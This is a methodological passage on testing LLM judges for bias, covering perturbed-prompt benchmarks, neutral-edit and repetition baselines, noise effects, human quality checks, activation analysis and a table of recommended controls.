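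Brocai and Becker conclude that overall consistency is a poor way to choose a judge. Their simulation supports this. All the simulated judges agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs, but those whose mistakes fell on far pairs recovered the ranking much less accurately. The evidence from real judges is weaker. Across 12 combinations of six judges and two datasets, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on far pairs and at 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. Only the first correlation is statistically significant, but 12 data points from six judges are too few to show that the second relationship is weak.

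The argument also works better for random flips than for biases. Random flips on close pairs average out over many comparisons, but if a judge always picks the longer answer in close pairs, its mistakes all favor the models that write longer answers. This matters most on a leaderboard where the top models are nearly equal. Lukassen and colleagues add that every flip matters when a single verdict determines whether to keep an answer or serves as a reward in training.

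In their own data, the mix of items strongly affects the flip rate. Among the preference pairs in the re-run, the TDMs flipped most often on those that compare a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-4-Turbo answer. The odds of a flip were 0.4 times as high for pairs that compare tested code with code by open models. A suite could therefore make every judge look more robust by including more code.

How close a pair of answers is also depends on the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, eight judges compared pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is always better. Qwen3-1.7B flipped 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models flipped 12 to 15%. Accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a judge that flips its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. But it also fits the idea that a pair can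 be a close call for a weak judge and easy for a strong one.

### Why one ranking of all scores would mislead

Even the direction of a bias can depend on the items and the prompt. When GPT-5.4 mini contradicted itself, it favored the first text in 97% of cases on Brocai and Becker's reading passages but in 3% on the essays. Both Ministral judges reversed in the same way, from 89% to 2%. A one-sided position test like JudgeBiasBench's would show a strong bias in these judges on the passages and almost none on the essays.

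The order of the answers also affects which verdicts enter a score. In JudgeBiasBench's position and superficial-reflection tests, the better answer is listed first at the start, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right about 83% of the time before the cue appeared. On the unedited bandwagon items, which come from the same source, it was right only 57% of the time. Its preference for the first position probably explains much of the difference. The BSR counts verdicts that were right because of this preference as correct verdicts that the judge might later get wrong.

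A suite's average score also depends on which tests it includes and how much weight each one gets. JudgeBiasBench weights each bias by its number of items, so bandwagon bias (500 items) counts 1.7 times as much as length bias (291 items). The choice of tests can matter more than the choice of judge. In the re-run, differences between tests accounted for 25% of the variation in how far the cues moved the TDMs' probabilities, while differences between models accounted for 1.4%.

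A high CALM score and a low JudgeBiasBench score are both good, but researchers can't convert one into the other without the individual verdicts. To compare two judges, a developer needs results for both on the same prompts, using the same score. Researchers can make this easier by releasing every verdict, as Lukassen and colleagues do, so that anyone can calculate RR, the excess, the accuracy and the BSR from the same records.

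## What a perturbed prompt can and cannot show

Most bias scores for LLM judges rest on the inference that if the verdict changes when only a cue in the prompt changes, the cue caused the new verdict. Because the cue has no bearing on quality, the benchmark counts the change as a bias.

A verdict can change after an edit for reasons other than bias. It might have changed anyway, since many judges give different verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice. The edit might have changed something besides the cue, such as the clarity of an answer. The cue might also be a fair reason to think less of an answer. Even without these problems, the result applies to planted cues in published items, and a judge may treat ordinary text differently. The excess subtracts the flips that occur when the same prompt is repeated, so it corrects only for random changes.

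### Every edit changes several things at once

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that nobody can change only one factor in a text. Replacing "he" with "she" in a medical question changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the vocabulary and other surface features of the text, and a model may react to those. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment because it combines the factor of interest with the words used to express it. "The effect of gender" has one definite value only if every way of writing the change gives the same result.

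The paper's main example uses 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and leaves out those where gender matters clinically. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when the researchers swapped all the gender words, and to 14.1% when GPT-5.2 instead paraphrased one random sentence in each question. The difference is about seven questions and isn't significant (*p* = 0.27), though the first result would look like gender bias on its own.

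This doesn't prove that gender had no effect. A rough calculation from the *p*-value shows that the data are compatible with a real difference of up to about 3 percentage points. A larger, 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a significant difference (*p* = 0.04). Even for that model, gender added only about 1.4 percentage points, far less than the raw figure of 7.4%.

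### The matched paraphrase

A fair comparison requires a paraphrase that changes as much of the text as the targeted edit does, because larger edits change more answers. In a test with 100 patient descriptions, GPT-5.2 paraphrased between 5 and 60% of the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when 5% of the tokens were paraphrased, and in 14% when 60% were. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes and give GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that matches it within half a percentage point.

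They then test whether the targeted edit has more effect than the paraphrase. For flip rates, they redraw the prompts at random 1,000 times and count how often the difference disappears. For models that reveal their probabilities, they prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the probabilities before and after the edit (*P* and *Q*) with their average (*M*):

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), summed over the possible answers

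Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares a judge's answer probabilities before and after the prompt is perturbed. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer doesn't flip, but the JSD is about 0.02. In simulations, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed.

The researchers applied these tests to MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found that a patient's gender and writing style affected language models' treatment advice. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all of them for the smaller of two models and a rewrite that added exclamations and words such as "really". But the method can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's.

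The null results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 100 descriptions and a strict correction for multiple tests, a modest effect could easily go undetected. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, so the targeted edit needs a larger effect to stand out against it.

Comparing flip rates can also miss a small but consistent bias. In another test, models classified the person in each of 4,472 short biographies as a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female reduced the odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" by almost 40%. Yet the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the model usually gave one answer such a high probability that the shift didn't change it. The researchers found the bias by measuring the direction of the shift as well as its size.

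### Adding the baseline to a judge suite

Yang and colleagues did not study judges, but their baseline would be simple to add. A suite already sends the judge each item with and without the cue, and it would also send a version with a neutral edit of the same size in the same place. If the cue is a fake citation, the neutral edit would reword about as many tokens of the same answer as the citation contains. If the cue is a sentence about what most people prefer, the neutral edit would be a sentence of similar length that favors neither answer.

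Large rewrites are harder to match with a paraphrase that changes as many tokens. When a targeted edit in the medical study changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a point of the target. The rest changed too few tokens, and while many fell only slightly short, a few fell far short. A better control for an emotional rewrite would be a neutral rewrite of the same answer, produced by the same model under the same rules.

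This baseline measures more than sending the same prompt again. Repetition reveals only the randomness in a judge's output, while a neutral edit also reveals how sensitive the judge is to wording. The two differ most for a very consistent judge such as Clef Flash, which never changed its verdict on a repeated request but sometimes did when the same text moved to different fields. Suppose a judge changes its verdicts on 100 items as follows:

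| Second prompt | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| The same prompt again | 4 |
| A neutral edit of the same size | 11 |
| The cue | 18 |

The perturbation changed 14 more verdicts than repetition did, but only 7 more than a neutral edit did. The medical study suggests that such gaps may be common. Of its 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a significantly larger effect than repetition, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond that of the paraphrase.

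The largest effects that the judge suites report would probably pass this test. In the 2026 re-run of CALM, emotional rewrites of the better answer misled the newer LLM judges in most cases, while the same kind of rewrite had little effect when applied to the worse answer. General sensitivity to rewording can't easily explain this difference. Effects of a few points, such as that of claimed majorities on the same judges, are more doubtful.

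### Typing errors can push verdicts in one direction

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that meaningless changes to a prompt can have one-sided effects on verdicts. A one-sided pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that the cue had an effect. It would indicate the cue if rewording only added random flips, because about as many verdicts should then change in one direction as in the other.

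Their judges perform a different task from the judges in the suites. Each item describes two people and asks a question that invites a stereotype. For example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Llama 3.1 8B wrote answers to 3,822 such items, built from 42 questions and 91 pairs of names. A judge then decides whether each answer supports the first person, the second person or neither.

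The researchers used three simple rules to add noise to the answers. One introduces typing errors, another adds informal spellings and fillers such as "lol", and the third removes punctuation and capitals. A combined version applies all three. The table shows the results when each word has a 30% chance of a typing error, which the researchers consider close to real user text. The "neutral" columns count verdicts that changed from neither person to one of them, or the reverse.

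| Judge | Typing errors: flips | Neutral to a side | A side to neutral | Combined: flips | Neutral to a side | A side to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 | 1.8% | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 | 2.1% | 28 | 38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 | 6.3% | 178 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 | 12.3% | 288 | 0 |

The paper calls a verdict's change from neutral to favoring one side "fabricated" bias and the reverse "erased" bias. For Llama, typing errors fabricated bias 120 times as often as they erased it. Llama's original verdicts were 55% neutral and 45% for one side, so unequal opportunities for the two kinds of change don't explain the imbalance. A few odd questions don't explain it either, because under combined noise, fabrication outnumbered erasure in 41 of the 42 questions and tied with it in the last. GPT-5.4 showed no significant imbalance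 under typing errors or combined noise.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict requires the judge to take in the whole answer, while a single surviving fragment is enough to suggest a side. The judge may instead default to a habitual reply when the text is hard to read. Llama chose the second person about twice as often as the first on the clean text, so swapping the two options would be a useful check. "Fabricated bias" is also a strong name for the result, because the researchers did not check whether the new verdicts matched a stereotype or whether the original ones were correct. They also didn't have people confirm that the noisy answers kept their meaning.

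Three findings still matter for tests of judges' own biases. The first is that noise in the prompt changed up to 12% of Llama's verdicts, although repeating the same prompt should have changed none, because the three open models ran without randomness in their output. A bias test with repetition as its only baseline would count all such changes as effects of its cue.

The noise also affected Llama about nine times as much as Gemma. A judge that reacts strongly to any disturbance will look more biased on every test, so each judge needs its own neutral baseline.

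The one-sided flips limit what JudgeBiasBench's significance test can show. A surplus of verdicts that change from right to wrong is evidence that the edit had a systematic effect, but something in the edit other than the cue may have caused it. The imbalance that Ryu and colleagues found may not occur in pairwise tests, though, because most of them have no neutral verdict.

### Do rewritten answers keep their quality?

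A judge's verdict should change if an edit makes an answer worse. The main doubt about emotional rewrites is still whether they do this, and neither CALM's student raters nor JudgeBiasBench's automatic filter settles it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reply most fully to this doubt in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They tested seven judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10, using 4,500 questions and seven kinds of cue. For two of the cues, length and tone, a language model rewrote the answer. Students compared 250 rewritten answers of each kind with the originals. Three students rated each pair on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, using a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality.

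The averages were between 2.94 and 3.02. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat anything within 0.30 of 3 as equivalent, and all the averages passed an equivalence test with that margin. Passing such a test is better evidence of equivalence than failing to find a difference, which could result from a small or noisy sample.

The check is less convincing for length than for tone. Some rewrites lengthen an answer and others shorten it, but the published averages combine both kinds. If the students slightly preferred the longer versions and disliked the shorter ones, the average could still be close to 3. Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 0.60 points for shortened answers, and the human ratings don't show whether people would have done the same.

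For tone, the students and the judge mostly agreed. Llama lowered its score by only 0.07 for the negative rewrites, such as one that complains about "wretched, damp moss". This result can't justify counting the much larger reactions in CALM as bias, because CALM uses different rewrites, pairwise comparison and answers that differ mainly in presentation. CALM's angry and fearful answers would need their own human ratings.

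### Notes attached to unchanged answers

Four of the cues are notes that leave the answer unchanged, so a lower score can't come from a damaged explanation. The table shows how much each note changed Llama's average score, which was 5.84 without a note.

| Subject of the note | Favorable note | Unfavorable note |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers' opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Careful revision, or no human review | +0.77 | −0.57 |
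| The author's identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| The model that wrote the answer (GPT-4 or GPT-2) | +0.01 | −0.38 |

A note can still be a reason for a lower score. If only 19% of reviewers really rated an answer highly, as one note claims, a sensible reader would look for a fault. To test this objection, Xu and colleagues had three students compare answers with and without the notes about reviewers, revision and identity. They also included answers with citation markers, which leave the prose unchanged. The average ratings were again close to 3 (2.96 to 3.04), and the researchers conclude that the judges overreact.

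This check is weaker than the one for rewrites because the students saw both versions and could tell that the answers were the same, while the judge saw only one version and had to decide how good it was. The prompts printed in the paper also have no place for the question, which would leave the judge with little besides the answer and the note. A fair comparison would have one group of people score single answers with the note and another group score them without it. People may well respond to such notes, since CoBBLEr's crowd workers followed an invented majority in 47% of pairs.

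The table also shows why a neutral note is needed, since praise from reviewers lowered Llama's score too. If praise and criticism changed the score by equal amounts in opposite directions, the 1.56-point drop would split into about 1.0 point for having a note at all and 0.55 for what it claims. This split is uncertain because criticism may affect the score more than praise does. A note that gives only the number of reviewers would help to measure it.

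### When distrust is sound judgment

If a judge recognizes that an answer cites an invented source, it has good reason to lower the score. The drop could then reflect knowledge rather than bias.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, adding a plausible invented citation barely changed Llama's average score. The unfavorable version, which adds "citation needed" markers and a statement that no source supports the claims, lowered the score by 0.79 points. The drop was 1.25 points on biomedical questions and 0.32 on social reasoning puzzles. Llama apparently gave missing sources more weight where claims depend on outside evidence, roughly as a careful reader would, though the drop may still be excessive.

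Comparing invented sources with real, relevant ones of the same form would help to separate sound distrust from a general dislike of citations.

### Evidence from inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also examined activations inside three open judges. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. They recorded the activation of the last token before the score. For answers whose score moved by at least two points, they subtracted the activation without the cue from the activation with it. They summarized these differences as a single direction for each cue.

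If this direction contributes to the effect, adding it to the activation for an unedited answer should lower the score, and subtracting it from the activation for an answer with the cue should bring the score back up. Both predictions held in Llama. Adding the direction for critical reviewers shifted the distribution of scores by 3.43 points, while random directions of the same strength shifted it by 0.31 on average. For missing citations, the figures were 1.62 and 0.21. Subtracting the matching direction removed 52 to 62% of the shift for the three cues in the paper's main comparison.

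The random directions are the counterpart of a neutral edit, and they make this strong evidence that the lower scores have a specific internal cause and aren't just Llama's response to any disturbance of its activations. Using one cue's direction in place of another's had less than half the effect of the correct direction but several times that of a random one, so the cues probably share part of their mechanism.

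The activation study supports the claim that the cues caused the lower scores, but it can't show whether those scores are biased or justified. If a judge lowers its score for a good reason, such as a factual error, that reason must also affect its activations, and adding the same change elsewhere could lower other scores. The part that the cues share might be a general doubt about the answer. Comparing the cue directions with one calculated from answers that contain real errors would help to distinguish these possibilities. The selection of cases also matters, because directions derived only from large score changes are likely to be related to scoring.

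### Artificial cues

Stating a cue outright makes it easy to control but unlike ordinary text, and the wording can make it unclear what the test measures. In the identity test by Xu and colleagues, the favorable note attributes the answer to an "LGBTQ+ advocate" and the unfavorable one to "a known extremist". The second note describes the views and credibility of the answer's writer as much as a social group. The 0.94-point drop is therefore not evidence that Llama would penalize a woman or a refugee, and it doesn't contradict the re-run of CALM, where identity notes had no more effect than a neutral one.

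A judge can also pass such a test and still be biased, because real texts usually reveal identity indirectly. Ryu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models judged speakers of African American English far more negatively than speakers of Standard American English when their texts had the same content. A judge that has learned to ignore explicit statements about identity may still react to dialect.

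The biographies used by Yang and colleagues are a useful compromise because the texts are real and the edit changes gendered words throughout instead of adding a label. A judge suite could do the same with names or dialect in answers, although dialect is harder to change without affecting clarity. Researchers could also compare answers that already differ in the feature being tested. Those are the most realistic, but they differ in other ways too, so the cause of a verdict would be harder to establish.

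### Public items and training data

CALM's items are public, and many other suites take their questions from older public benchmarks, so a newer judge may have been trained on the questions, the answers or even the cues. Comparing its verdicts with and without the cue doesn't remove this problem. A judge that has memorized the correct answer will have higher confidence in it, and in the re-run, cues usually flipped confident verdicts less often. Such a judge would look more robust than it is on unfamiliar questions.

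A judge may also have learned the form of the test. If its training data contained many sentences claiming that 90% of people prefer a wrong answer, it could learn to distrust such sentences without becoming less sensitive to popular opinion in general. Either this or a real improvement could explain the fall in bandwagon bias between the 2024 judges and those of 2026.

Writing new answers to old questions only partly prevents prior exposure. Xu and colleagues had six models write the answers for their study, so the judges are unlikely to have memorized them, but the questions come from nine public benchmarks and may be familiar. To measure the effect of prior exposure, researchers could write new questions of similar difficulty, word the cues differently and keep both private until the test is over. A larger excess on the new items would suggest that the public ones understate the bias.

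### Controls for a sound test

Each of these faults calls for a different control. The table also includes three faults that other studies of judges have already exposed.

| Fault | Control |
|---|---|
| The judge changes verdicts at random | Send the unchanged prompt twice and calculate the excess |
| The judge reacts to any rewording | Make a neutral edit of the same size in the same place |
| The judge reacts to one phrasing of the cue | Use several wordings |
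| The rewrite makes the answer worse | Have people who don't know the purpose of the edit rate the clarity and quality of both versions |
| The cue is a fair reason for a lower score | Compare real cues with invented ones, and have people judge under the same conditions as the model |
| The judge dislikes a cue that appears only on worse answers | Put the cue on each answer in turn |
| A preference for one position distorts the result | Show every pair in both orders |
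| The judge keeps its verdict because it ignores the answers | Include edits that should change the verdict |
| The cue is unlike anything in real text | Change features throughout real answers, such as names or dialect |
| The judge saw the items in training | Use new, unpublished questions and cues |

The automatic controls need a manageable number of prompts. For one wording of one cue, a suite could send the original prompt twice, two versions with the cue (one for each answer) and two with a neutral edit, all in both answer orders. That makes 12 prompts per item, or 5,268 for a set the size of CALM's 439 preference pairs. CoBBLEr used about twice as many for a single bias test. Human ratings cost more, but a random sample of pairs would be enough if it included some on which the judge changed its verdict and some on which it didn't.
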